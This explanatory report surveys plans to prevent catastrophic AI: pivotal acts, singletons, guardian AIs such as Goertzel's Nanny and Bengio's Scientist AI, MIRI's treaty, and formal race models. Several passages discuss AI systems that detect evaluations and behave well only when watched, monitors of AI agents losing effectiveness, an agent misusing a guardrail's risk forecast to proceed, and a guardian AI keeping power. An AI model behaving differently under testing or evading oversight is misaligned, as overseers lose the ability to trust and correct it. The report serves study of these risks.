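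Yudkowsky thought that a future in which many superintelligences each run their own community would not last. If people keep creating new ones, an aggressor will eventually appear. For example, if each new AI has a 1% chance of being an aggressor that can defeat all the others, the chance of getting safely through 100 of them is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. A single AI that stops all the others and is 80% likely to be friendly would be safer.

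The comparison changes if established AIs can defend themselves. If they defeated nine aggressors out of ten, the chance of surviving 100 newcomers would be about 90%, and many AIs would be safer than one. Yudkowsky admitted that the most advanced technology might favour either attack or defence. He also objected to a world where defence wins, because a cruel AI with impregnable defences could create and torture trillions of conscious minds and no one could stop it.

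Yudkowsky thought a friendly AI would probably become a "Sysop", an operating system for the solar system. People could do what they liked with the matter they owned, but if someone tried to turn it into a laser aimed at a neighbour's house, the Sysop would stop them, as a computer blocks a forbidden command. Yudkowsky wanted the AI, not its programmers, to choose this arrangement. It would do so if the facts favoured it, and would choose several independent civilisations if concentrating power proved too dangerous.

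The Sysop is one kind of singleton. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, explains that a singleton also controls the major features of its territory, such as taxation, but need not be an AI or a dictatorship. A democratic world republic could be one, and so could a moral code that spread everywhere because its followers favored each other. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, including arms races.

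Bostrom thinks a singleton might be "perpetually stable" once it exists. If it began with a decisive technological lead, it could use that lead to keep others from catching up. It could also use surveillance, lie detection and mind control to stop internal challenges before they grew. Nobody would gain by trying to break the arrangement, since the attempt would fail.

But the same tools would keep a bad singleton in power. When one country goes wrong today, others can overtake it, invade it, take in its emigrants or show its people a better way to live. Under a singleton, no other country would exist to do these things. Bostrom also warned that creating a singleton by force, while opponents still had significant power, would have its own drawbacks and risks.

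### A smaller task for the AI

Running the solar system is a lot to ask of the first superintelligence, and Yudkowsky later proposed a narrower task, which he called a *pivotal act*. The AI would do one thing that stopped anyone else from building a catastrophic AI. His usual example is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI. Dai notes that Yudkowsky has a different task in mind, which he has kept secret.

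The AI researcher Andrew Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, quotes Yudkowsky's explanation, from an essay called *AGI Ruin*, of what such an act must achieve. Stopping one company is not enough if an open-source group destroys the world a year later. Letting a language model loose on social media to make scientifically literate arguments might be nice, but it would not stop anyone. Yudkowsky argues that no weak AI could do the job:

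1. People cannot stop all dangerous AI projects by themselves, because those who oppose them are about as capable as they are.
2. They therefore need an AI that can do things they could not work out how to do.
3. An AI that capable could also do enormous harm, so its operators cannot rely on its weakness to keep them safe.

The operators would have to trust the AI before they used it, because they could not fully check its plan. People can often check an answer that they could not have found, such as a mathematical proof. But the success of a plan to disable the world's chips depends on how machines, companies and armies respond, and the operators would have to rely on the AI's predictions for much of that.

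Preventing other superintelligences may not require a superintelligence. Governments already have the power to close data centres and chip factories, but they have not agreed to do so. An AI too weak to overpower anybody might help them agree, for example by making a treaty easier to verify. Other proposals would use a guardian AI of limited ability that only has to delay the development of superintelligence.

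It is also unclear how long the effect of one act would last. Dai objects that if an AI burned all the GPUs, everyone would start building new ones the next day. The AI would also have to destroy the factories, and then any replacements, for as long as dangerous AI remained possible, which is much of what a singleton would do.

### How the intention itself could do harm

Critch (2022) argues in *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* that a plan like this does damage long before anyone has an AI that could carry it out. He accepts that badly built AGI could cause human extinction, and that one of the other projects probably will cause it if the world lets them continue after the first safe AGI. But he rejects the conclusion that the first project should shut the others down by force, whether by hacking them, destroying their hardware, running media campaigns to close them, or threatening to do so.

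Staff change jobs and talk, so other companies would learn that a rival was planning a pivotal act. They would see that it was willing to destroy their property, and might fear for their lives if the attack went wrong. Critch expects them to become more desperate to finish first and to take more risks. A trust dilemma stays peaceful only while each builder thinks its rival may hold back, and a rival planning a pivotal act has more or less announced that it will race. States would have the same reason for alarm and more ways to respond, including sabotage.

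Critch also thinks the plan would damage the organisation that adopted it. The organisation would need to hire people who could tolerate a hostile stance towards the rest of the world. As it grew, its members would suspect that newcomers with different opinions might betray the plan. Its chief executive would have to wonder whether employees willing to violate other people's boundaries for the greater good would one day steal the AI on a thumb drive. If the team got a powerful AI, its members would feel pressure to use it quickly, before competitors could defend themselves.

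Critch's predictions are plausible, but he supports them with reasoning rather than data. The Singularity Institute's history is a partial test. Dai cites an account that Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first heard of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and that Yudkowsky later introduced the company's founders to the investor Peter Thiel. A reader of Dai's post replies that this came from talking about superintelligence, not from trying to build it. The reader guesses that DeepMind's founders never feared losing to the Institute because they expected it to fail. If so, the Institute's intention to build superintelligence did little to speed up the race, but only because nobody took the Institute seriously as a competitor, and rivals would take a leading company more seriously.

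Critch would rather involve outsiders early. Before a company has AGI, it will probably develop other surprising capabilities, which it can show to influential people who had thought them impossible. Those people can then help regulate the whole industry. He agrees that humanity should have ways to shut down a runaway AI, such as devices that destroy electronics with an electromagnetic pulse, but he doesn't want AGI companies to be the ones planning to build them.

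In his later post, Critch imagines an "AI immune system", which combines a much more secure internet with a network of pulse devices that disable any equipment running rogue AIs. It would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on the world, but he would call it a *pivotal process* if many states and companies each built a part. He thinks the process is safer because it happens piece by piece and causes less alarm, though he does not predict that it will succeed.

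### Replies to Critch

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes* that the immune system sounds less frightening than burning GPUs only because Critch describes it vaguely. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world and use violence against countries that refused. Other readers objected that a system complex enough to recognise a rogue AI would probably be complex enough for the AI to hack, and that it is unclear what an American system should do about a rogue AI in China.

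This is a convincing criticism of Critch's example, but it does not show that a single company would do the job better. Both plans involve coercion, but several governments acting openly would give rivals a chance to negotiate and inspect, so they would have less reason to strike first.

A reader of *"Pivotal Act" Intentions* thinks the main disagreement is about whether institutions will act at all. In this reader's view, people favour pivotal acts because they see no way to make the United Nations care, and they don't consider "humanity should do it" a plan. Another reader describes a trade-off between technical and political ability. A group that can persuade nobody needs an AI strong enough to overrule everyone, but with enough political support it may need very little from its AI. Critch liked this framing, which makes the choice between technical and political approaches a matter of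 degree.

Another reader questions a premise that Critch and his opponents share, suggesting that even if other projects continued, the first safe AI might protect people by developing vaccines, deterring attackers and helping rivals reach agreements. That would work only if defence can keep up with attack, which also determines whether many AIs are safer than one.

Some critics challenge supporters of pivotal acts to name one from the past three billion years. They add that engineers make nuclear power stations safe with many layers of protection, and rarely with one heroic intervention. Defenders answer that AGI is new and has its own causes and effects, so a general rule about complex systems cannot show whether AGI is an exception.

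That is a fair answer to anyone who treats the rule as proof. But if there is no historical parallel, there is also no historical support for the belief that one group could take a technology away from the whole world. The closest parallel may be the period from 1945 to 1949, when the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons but did not stop the Soviet Union from building its own.

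### Whether anyone can know that an AI is friendly

An AI's builders would have to know that it was friendly before they used it for a pivotal act or let it become a singleton. Yudkowsky discussed this in October 2013 with three sceptics, including Dario Amodei, now the head of Anthropic (transcript in Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy*, 2013). Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, asked why statistical tests could not show that an AI would behave well.

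Yudkowsky said he trusted such tests to show what they actually measure. If a thousand draws from a barrel are all good, the next draw from it will very probably be good too. But when an AI that has passed ten thousand simulations enters the real world, the draws no longer come from the same barrel. A superintelligence would have options that no earlier test could have offered it. He did not believe statistical testing could make anyone even 90% sure that a superintelligence would be friendly.

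Self-modification makes the problem harder, because any change to an AI's code might alter its goals. Suppose an AI rewrites itself a million times, and each change has an independent one-in-a-million chance of corrupting its goals. Its goals have about a 37% chance of surviving. To raise that to 99%, the builders would have to cut the risk per change to one in 100 million. This is why Yudkowsky wanted safety to shape the design from the start.

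Steinhardt thought builders could add safety later with more technical work, and Amodei doubted that opaque, statistically trained components would necessarily make an AI dangerous. The industry has since built its strongest systems almost entirely from such components.

Testing has since become harder because the AI may realise it is being tested. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2, one of Anthropic's strongest models, considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

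This makes good behaviour less informative, though it doesn't mean that the model was faking, since a friendly AI might notice a test too. Suppose testers think an AI is equally likely to be friendly or an imitator. The imitator suspects a test 96% of the time and behaves well when it does and badly when it doesn't. One passed test raises the chance that the AI is friendly from 50% to only 51%. A hundred passes would raise it to 98% if the imitator's lapses were independent of one another. But a cleverer imitator might behave well in every test, whether it noticed or not, and wait until it could clearly win.

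The AI Security Institute says that alignment is not solved and that AI agents have misbehaved in recent incidents, including one during the Institute's own testing. Developers therefore often use one frontier AI to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and written reasoning, and tries to stop it before it does harm. The Institute finds that several properties that make this monitoring possible are weakening. Even a good monitor would be of limited use in a pivotal act, because it might be unable to understand the AI's plans.

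Research on training is more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, measured how different kinds of training changed how often older Claude models misbehaved in a test made up of fictional dilemmas. Training a model to advise people on ethical dilemmas cut its own misbehaviour in the test to about zero, even though giving advice is a very different task. Documents about Anthropic's account of how Claude should act and why also helped, as did stories about AIs behaving well. Training a model directly on cases like those in the test improved its test score but not its results in separate audits.

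Training can teach an AI something broader than its examples, but a good test score doesn't show that it has done so. Lindsey is more pessimistic in *Interpretability team priorities update* (2026), which he wrote for the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models. He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

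Both findings can be true, because some kinds of training carry over to new situations much better than others. Developers can look for failures in ordinary use and correct them, but a pivotal act would put the AI in a situation unlike any in its training, and a serious failure there might leave nobody able to correct it.

### MIRI turns to a treaty

In 2013, MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute, began to qualify its plan to build a friendly AI. *Friendly AI Research as Effective Altruism* (2013) describes a compromise between Yudkowsky and Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's director, over a new mission statement. MIRI would do research, raise awareness and give advice, and would build a superintelligence itself only "as necessary". Muehlhauser hoped this would never be necessary and noted that few people thought a non-profit could be first. Yudkowsky was less hesitant in the Open Philanthropy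 conversation a few months later. He said civilisation wasn't handling the problem, so MIRI's mission was to "just go do it", though he accepted that another sufficiently careful project might build the superintelligence instead.

MIRI now wants nobody to build a superintelligence until it is safe to do so. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), write for its technical governance team. They propose a halt led by the United States and China that could last for decades. The agreement would limit the number of calculations anyone could use to train an AI:

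| Calculations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Fewer than 10²² | Allowed without approval |

Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations, so the limit is below what developers have already used. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a monitored facility. At a realistic 10¹⁵ calculations per second each, 16 of these chips would take about two years to reach the limit. The agreement would also restrict research into better algorithms, because they could make even small training runs dangerous.

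The main reason for the halt is that nobody knows how to align a superintelligence. Training automatically sets billions or trillions of numbers inside an AI, and no one can give it a particular goal by adjusting them by hand. Scher and colleagues think developers are not on track to solve this in time, and they consider even a 10% chance of extinction unacceptable. They also think restraint by careful developers alone would achieve little. If only the United States paused, a Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both paused but did not enforce the halt elsewhere, another country might catch up in a couple of years.

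Two assumptions behind the original plan have therefore changed. In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that AI would eventually come within reach of a lone hacker and that friendliness would be a small part of the work. MIRI now thinks, like Aguirre, that inspectors can track the chips that frontier AI requires, and that alignment is too difficult to finish in time. Both changes strengthen the case for a treaty over building first.

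The old objection to a ban still partly holds. Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for their agreement does not exist, and that new methods of developing AI could make the agreement less effective. It would also involve the coercion that Yudkowsky accused Critch of leaving vague, since the coalition could impose sanctions on reluctant countries and would have to suppress dangerous projects outside the agreement. MIRI still believes that one dangerous project anywhere could cause a catastrophe, but it now wants governments to prevent such projects, whereas Yudkowsky once expected a friendly AI to do so.

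Dai argues that the original plan would have been bad even if alignment had been easy, because a small team working quickly and in secret is likely to miss its own mistakes. Cryptographers have published security proofs, invited every expert to look for flaws, and discovered years later that a proof depended on a false assumption. Dai thinks that if MIRI's ideas had almost worked, MIRI would have had a high chance of destroying the world.

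A reader of Dai's post replies that the plan would be worth carrying out if the team had a real solution, had checked it repeatedly, and had found a sane and moral way to decide how to govern the result. Dai doubts that a fast and secret project could meet those conditions. A builder with a long enough lead could publish its design for others to check, but rivals could then use the design to narrow the lead.

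## A limited guardian AI that buys time

A builder that doesn't know how to make a superintelligence friendly might still be able to build a weaker AI to stop dangerous AIs while people work on the harder problem. People would have to trust this *guardian AI* with a great deal of power for a limited time, and it would then have to give that power up.

### Goertzel's AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out the best-known design in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He agreed with Yudkowsky that voluntary restraint would fail, because if the United States stopped developing AI, China and Russia would see an opportunity. But he thought nobody had any idea how to build Yudkowsky's friendly superintelligence. He instead proposed a "mildly superhuman" AI that would keep the world under control for up to 200 years and then leave, as a nanny does when the children have grown up.

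Goertzel did not give a reason for every part of his sketch, so some of the purposes in this table are inferences.

| Part of the Nanny | What it is meant to prevent |
|---|---|
| Intelligence as far above ours as ours is above apes' | People outwitting it, or a much greater mind that nobody could predict |
| Surveillance of the whole world, online and offline | Secret AI or weapons projects |
| Control of robots, factories, vehicles and buildings | Projects that ignore an order to stop |
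| A strong inhibition against changing its goals | Gradual loss of its good intentions |
| A strong inhibition against rapidly changing its intelligence | The Nanny itself becoming a superintelligence |
| A duty to help end disease, involuntary death and scarcity | Avoidable suffering during the wait |
| A duty to block technologies that threaten its other goals | Rival AIs and new weapons |
| A strong inhibition against acts that a strong majority would oppose if they knew of them in advance | Tyranny |
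| A duty to consider claims that it is misreading its goals | Permanent mistakes |
| A duty to hand over to a more intelligent AI within 200 years | Permanent rule |

Goertzel called the idea odious, as he thought government was, and asked critics for a less odious alternative that was still realistic.

Goertzel calls the Nanny "mildly" superhuman, but the word understates the gap he describes. When critics asked how the Nanny would notice somebody building a smarter AI, he compared it to an intelligent person supervising a room full of chimps. That may answer the critics' question, but it also implies that humans couldn't check the Nanny's work.

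### Whether a guardian is easier to make safe

In 2012 Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that making a Nanny safe would require solving most, if not all, of the problems of making a friendly AI, according to a summary on the discussion site LessWrong. This is more true of some parts of the design than others.

The Nanny should be able to preserve its goals much more easily than an AI that rewrites itself a million times. But it has to keep up with two centuries of new technology, so it can't stop learning. If it made ten updates a year, each with a one-in-10,000 chance of corrupting its goals, those goals would have an 82% chance of lasting 200 years and a 98% chance of lasting a 20-year term.

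Choosing the goals is hardly any easier. To respect the majority's wishes, the Nanny must predict what billions of people would think of a plan they have never heard of, and their reaction would depend on who explained it and how. Even if it predicted this perfectly, the Nanny could still do something that 40% of people bitterly opposed.

Correcting the Nanny is no easier. Goertzel admits that it might misinterpret its duty to consider whether it is misinterpreting things. He answered only "Oops" to the question of what would happen if somebody spotted a fatal flaw just after launch.

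Goertzel also responded to the researcher Steve Omohundro's argument that almost any AI would seek resources and power. He replied that this applied mainly to AIs competing with rough equals, and the Nanny would have none. But Muehlhauser and Bostrom's version of the argument doesn't depend on competition, and more power would nearly always help the Nanny stay ahead of everyone for 200 years.

Finally, Goertzel assumed the builders would write explicit goals into a design they understood. He conceded the job might be harder if they copied the human brain without understanding it well. Builders of today's strongest systems face a similar difficulty because they cannot set an AI's goals directly.

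Muehlhauser and Salamon's objection therefore mostly succeeds against Goertzel's version. But much of the difficulty comes from having the Nanny govern. A guardian that only had to find illegal AI projects would need far less information about what people want.

*Global Solutions vs. Local Solutions for the AI Safety Problem* (Turchin, Denkenberger and Green, 2019) describes four levels of guardian. The simplest is a surveillance network with little intelligence, followed by a large AI that relies on stored knowledge, a network of narrow AIs acting as police, and Goertzel's Nanny, the most capable. Turchin and his colleagues hope for a level at which the guardian is strong enough to control AI research but weak enough for people to control.

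### AI police made of narrow systems

Alexey Turchin's *Narrow AI Nanny*, written around 2018, describes a guardian AI that acts as police. It would be a narrow AI, which does one kind of task well, such as recognising faces or finding patterns in financial records. It would identify every laboratory and researcher able to build a superintelligence and monitor them for early signs of forbidden work. Turchin compares this to Palantir software that New Orleans used to identify potential criminals from their social network activity.

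A pattern detector has no plans for the world, so it avoids many of the Nanny's problems. But somebody has to judge its alarms. Suppose it watches 10,000 sites, five of which hide an illegal project. If it flagged 99% of the illegal sites and 1% of the innocent ones, it would raise about 105 alarms, and only about five would be real. Inspectors could visit all 105 sites if the owners let them in. If one owner were a nuclear power and refused, somebody would have to decide whether to use force over an alarm that was about 95% likely to be false.

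Putting the police in place is harder still. Turchin expects the intelligence service of a nuclear superpower, most probably the United States or China, to do it. The service would use narrow AI to gain a decisive strategic advantage, take over the world, and then install the monitoring. He thinks the advantage might last no more than a year. The service would also have to know that it was ahead, which would require very intrusive surveillance of its rivals.

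If the superpower overestimated its lead, the attempt could start a world war. If it succeeded, the result could be a totalitarian world government, or a corrupt one that used the system for private gain. Turchin says the plan could be dangerous and immoral, and he does not recommend it. He would much prefer countries to form a United Nations committee peacefully, though he thinks even this committee would need AI police.

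His plan also relied on narrow AI advancing while general AI lagged. The strongest systems today are general-purpose models, so a state that gained an advantage through AI would probably be using the technology it wanted to suppress. The policing half of the plan remains more plausible, because governments could use narrow detectors to enforce a treaty like MIRI's without conquest.

### A guardian that only predicts

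Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of deep learning, would limit the AI's goals but not its intelligence. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains the world and estimates probabilities but has no goals. People could use it to do scientific research, check actions that other AIs propose, and learn how to build smarter AIs safely.

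Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe how it would work:

1. Software relabels the training text. "This drug is safe" becomes a record that a particular author wrote those words on a particular date. Only things like direct measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts.
2. A model, the Predictor, learns to estimate how likely statements are to be true, given all these records. If somebody asks whether the drug is safe, it should give its own estimate, not repeat what people usually write. A text in which someone lies is evidence about that person rather than behaviour to copy.
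3. A separate layer of code decides whether to release an answer or allow an action.

Training must never reward the Predictor for the effects of its predictions. For example, an election forecaster rewarded when its published forecasts came true might learn to discourage one side's voters. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset, so influencing events would not improve its score.

To check a proposed action, the system estimates the probability *p*₁ of a specified harm if the action goes ahead, and the probability *p*₀ if the system does nothing. It blocks the action if

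log[p₁ / (1 − p₁)] − log[p₀ / (1 − p₀)] > α,

where α is a threshold that the operators choose. With natural logarithms and α = 1, an action may multiply the odds of harm by about 2.7. If doing nothing carries a 0.1% risk, the system allows actions that raise it to 0.27%. If doing nothing carries a 10% risk, it allows actions that raise it to 23%. Operators would therefore have to tighten the threshold as the world became more dangerous, which is also when they would be under most pressure to loosen it.

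The 2026 paper proves that the chance of training producing a dangerous Predictor is at most *C* × *R*. Here *R* is the largest share of dangerous Predictors among those that score equally well in training, and *C* is the largest factor by which training can multiply this share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were 1,000, the chance would be at most one in a million.

Bengio and colleagues argue, but do not prove, that both numbers should be small. They expect *R* to be small because the harms they consider would require many coordinated false verdicts or very large errors. If a harmful plan had to pass 20 checks and each had an independent 5% chance of missing it, all 20 would miss it about once in 10²⁶ attempts. But if every check shared the same blind spot, all 20 would miss it 5% of the time.

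The proof does not cover honest mistakes, such as a blind spot caused by missing data. It also does not cover deliberate misuse or inputs designed to fool the Predictor. A guardian would have to deal with all of these, since anyone trying to get a dangerous AI past it would look for its blind spots.

### What exists in late 2026

Bengio launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the system, with $40 million from philanthropists, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* In September 2026, LawZero (2026) announced up to C$300 million more from Canada and Germany. The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports that LawZero's immediate goal is a guardrail that companies could attach to existing models.

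The complete Scientist AI is still a research project. The 2026 safety paper sets out what the relabelling step must achieve but gives no finished algorithm for it. Evidence from other systems also gives reason for caution. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) describes an agent that took a different guardrail's forecast of zero risk as confirmation that it had met all the conditions for an action, and then took the action.

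### Whom a predictor can stop

A system that only predicts cannot stop anyone by itself. *AI Safety* (2026) treats Scientist AI as part of a larger arrangement in which other software acts on its forecasts and independent checks compensate for some of its mistakes. This arrangement could work well inside a company that installs it, but it would not stop a rival that refused to install it.

Suppose ten companies each have a 2% chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Together they have about an 18% chance each year. If nine of them install a guardrail that cuts their own risk to 0.1%, the total falls to 2.9%, and the tenth company accounts for more than two-thirds of what remains. That is a large improvement, but over ten years the chance of catastrophe would still be about 25%. To gain much more time, governments would have to make the tenth company install the guardrail too.

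*On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (2025) raises a different problem. Bengio and colleagues accept that a guardrail must be as intelligent as the AI it checks. But if people already have a trustworthy AI that is just as capable, it is unclear why they would use the untrusted one.

Customers may want an AI that does things, and the Predictor only answers questions. But its owners could turn it into an agent with a simple program that lists possible actions, asks the Predictor which is most likely to achieve their goal, and carries it out. Bengio and colleagues expect people to build such agents, but their safety proof doesn't cover them. The Predictor's lack of goals does not restrain its owners, so in this report's terms it would be a controllable AI, not a friendly one.

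People would also have to specify which harms it should look for. LessWrong's *FAI-complete* argues that even an AI tool must make complex choices about what resources to use and how to present its answers, and that a bad choice could be catastrophic. Scientist AI leaves fewer choices to the machine because its basic output is a probability. But if nobody lists "a company gains control of the government" as a harm, the guardrail has no basis for blocking it.

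### Who decides that the guardian's term is over

Even a guardian AI that worked would eventually have to give up power. Goertzel set the limit at 200 years, a figure he chose for convenience. His wording allows an earlier handover, but when a critic asked what would happen if someone learned to build a friendly AI after 20 years, he said people would have to be patient for the other 180. He suggested launching the Nanny again if nobody had learned how after 200 years. His 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, also considers a Nanny that prevents superintelligence "eternally".

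With a fixed end date, nobody has to judge whether the world is ready. But if no safe successor existed on the last day, the Nanny would have to hand the world to an unsafe AI or break its promise. People could avoid that choice by relaunching the Nanny, but if they did so whenever the problem remained unsolved, its term would have no real end date.

The guardian could instead step down once people knew how to build a safe superintelligence. It would probably be the best-informed judge of whether they did, but it would lose power by deciding that they did. People might never learn how, because the guardian would forbid dangerous experiments, and some of those might be the only way to find out whether a design was safe. Goertzel's Nanny must also block technologies that threaten its other goals, such as a more intelligent AI. People could therefore develop its successor only if the Nanny let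 them.

A temporary guard could become a permanent government without anyone seizing power, even if people voted on each new term. Voters would depend on the Nanny for food and medicine, and it would control the systems they used to learn how dangerous the alternatives were. They might have good reasons to choose another term every time.

Someone might also seize power. Goertzel, like Yudkowsky, thought that power need not corrupt an AI, but the Nanny's builders would be human and could give themselves a secret override. He replied that others would probably capture and torture builders they suspected of this. That threat would deter only builders who expected to be caught before their Nanny could protect them. His better suggestion was an open, international and democratic project, in which many people could look for an override.

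### Making the promise credible

A promise to hand over power is credible if the people who made it would be worse off breaking it than keeping it. Suppose the people who run a guardian value staying in power at 100, leaving peacefully at 40, and being thrown out at 0. They will leave willingly only if they think they would have more than a 60% chance of being thrown out if they tried to stay. But a guardian that can find and stop every secret AI project can probably find and stop a revolt too. Somebody else must therefore keep a source of power that the guardian and its operators cannot take.

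Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some agreements to share power are feasible only if people make them before AI becomes overwhelmingly capable. It also recommends spreading data centres and the chip supply chain across democratic countries. For a guardian AI, this would mean settling the terms of its departure before anyone switched it on, and running it on hardware that no single government controlled.

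The guardian could, for example, need fresh permission every year from six of nine governments and shut down without it. Its supporters would then have to win agreement to keep it, whereas under Goertzel's plan its opponents might have to overthrow it. Requiring all nine governments to agree would let any one of them end the arrangement and restart the race, while requiring only five would let a bloc keep the guardian in power against the wishes of the other four.

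Giving the guardian fewer powers would also help. Governments could remove, without much disruption, a system that inspected chips and reported violations, but they would find it far harder to remove one that ran the factories and the food supply. The duties that make Goertzel's Nanny pleasant to live under therefore also make it difficult to remove.

But a guardian that is easy to dismiss is also easier to defeat, because anyone who wanted to build a superintelligence could bribe or threaten the governments that renewed the guardian's permission. Those governments would have to resist for as long as the guardian was needed. If they could do that, they could probably also enforce a treaty like MIRI's, and the guardian would mainly make inspections cheaper and more thorough.

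## Models of how trying to be first affects safety

A careful builder can use a friendly or guardian AI to stop dangerous AIs only if the builder finishes before less careful rivals. But hurrying leaves less time for safety and may make rivals hurry too. Researchers have built several formal models of this problem. Most of the numbers in them are assumptions, so the models are better at showing what makes a race more dangerous than at estimating how dangerous the present one is.

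### Trading safety for speed

Much of the later work starts from a model that Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) set out in *Racing to the Precipice*:

1. Each of *n* teams has an ability *c*, drawn at random between 0 and µ.
2. Each team chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety).
3. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*. The team with the highest score builds the first AI.
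4. The winner's AI is safe with probability *s*. Otherwise it causes a disaster for everyone.

A team that drops every precaution gains one point, so µ measures how much ability matters compared with taking risks. If µ is 0.1, even the weakest team can overtake a strong, careful one by dropping its precautions, but if µ is 10, doing so seldom changes the result.

Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. Enmity ranges from 0, where a team doesn't care who wins, to 1, where it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

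Suppose no team knows anybody's ability, including its own, and all choose the same safety level *s*. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/µ. Winning in a rival's place is worth *se* to it, so it gains ε*se*/µ. But it also loses ε/*n*, because it already had a 1/*n* chance of winning and would now win with a less safe AI. The gain and the loss are equal when *s* = µ/(*en*), which is the Nash equilibrium.

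If abilities are public, only the leader's margin Δ over the second team matters. To overtake a leader with safety *s*, the second team would have to cut its own safety to *s* − Δ. Its expected payoff would be *s* − Δ if it won and *s*(1 − *e*) if it let the leader win, so it has no reason to overtake if *s* is at most Δ/*e*. The leader therefore chooses a safety level of Δ/*e*, or complete safety if its margin is larger than *e*.

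The formulas for all three cases are below, where *x* is the winner's ability.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety (at most 1) | Chance of disaster if µ is small | Chance of disaster if µ is larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability | µ/(en) | 1 − µ/(en), for µ < en | 0 |
| Only its own | x/(en − e + 1) | 1 − µn/[(n + 1)(en − e + 1)], for µ < en − e + 1 | (en − e + 1)ⁿ/[(n + 1)µⁿ] |
| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)], for µ < e | 1 − µ/[e(n + 1)] + (µ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/[e(n + 1)µⁿ] |

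With µ = 2, they give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own ability | Teams know everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 | 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More enmity always makes the race more dangerous, and more teams usually do too. The exception is when teams know only their own ability and ability matters a great deal, because only weak teams then take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others. With µ = 5 and *e* = 0.5, the chance of disaster is 1.3% with five teams and 3% with two. Armstrong and colleagues still think persuading teams to merge would usually help.

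### Whether builders should know how far others have got

The model's most surprising result is that the race is safest when no team knows any team's ability, including its own. Knowing every team's ability is usually more dangerous than each team knowing only its own. But with two teams, µ = 1 and *e* = 0.5, knowing every team's ability lowers the chance of disaster from 56% to 42%.

Secrecy helps here because each team chooses once and cannot respond to the others. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh 2026), two firms can instead change speed at any time. Their top speed is 1, and safety research advances at a steady rate *g*. A disaster can happen whenever the more capable firm's AI is ahead of safety research, and it ends both firms' profits. A firm's profits grow at rate α as its own AI improves and shrink at rate β as its rival's does.

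In the simplest case, the rate of disaster is a constant λ whenever AI is ahead of safety research. If λ is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), firms that start level cannot sustain restraint. If λ is above (1 − *g*)α, a permanent race is not an equilibrium. Between these thresholds, racing and restraint are both equilibria. With α = 2, β = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the thresholds are 0.5 and 1. If safety research speeds up to *g* = 0.9, they fall to 0.1 and 0.2, so restraint becomes possible at a fifth of the previous disaster rate. A builder that wants a safer race could therefore help by speeding up safety research for everyone.

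In the restrained equilibrium, a leader that isn't too far ahead of safety research waits for its rival to catch up, and the two then advance together. The leader gives up its lead in exchange for its rival's restraint. This requires each firm to see what the other is doing. If firms can hide new AIs before releasing them, then at intermediate levels of danger restraint survives only if they can't hide them for long.

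More openness does not always help, however. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can stop only once and may suspect that a rival will never stop. If trust is low enough, every equilibrium ends in disaster. At intermediate trust, faster detection can at first make things worse, because each firm can wait to see the other stop instead of stopping immediately. If detection becomes faster still, stopping is stable again.

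AI companies release new systems often and can change their plans when a rival does, so these later models fit them better than one in which everybody chooses once. The later models give little reason to think that secrecy makes a race safer.

### When both sides would rather pause

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a disaster is never worse than the victory of a bitterly hated rival. Roussel and colleagues drop this assumption in a model of two states. A safe win is worth 1 and a safe loss 1 − *W*, where *W* is the winner's advantage. If either state builds an uncontrolled superintelligence, both lose *C*, which has no upper limit.

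In this model, each state either races or pauses. A state that races and wins has a 15% risk of losing control, a figure Roussel and colleagues base on surveys of AI researchers. A pause is a temporary halt for safety, after which one state still wins the contest.

In this simplified illustration, two equally capable builders, A and B, each choose to pause or race, and *W* = 1. A builder that races alone is certain to finish first. The total risk of disaster is 15% whether one or both race. A's payoff is listed first.

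| | B pauses | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A pauses** | 0.5, 0.5 | −0.15C, 0.85 − 0.15C |
| **A races** | 0.85 − 0.15C, −0.15C | 0.425 − 0.15C, 0.425 − 0.15C |

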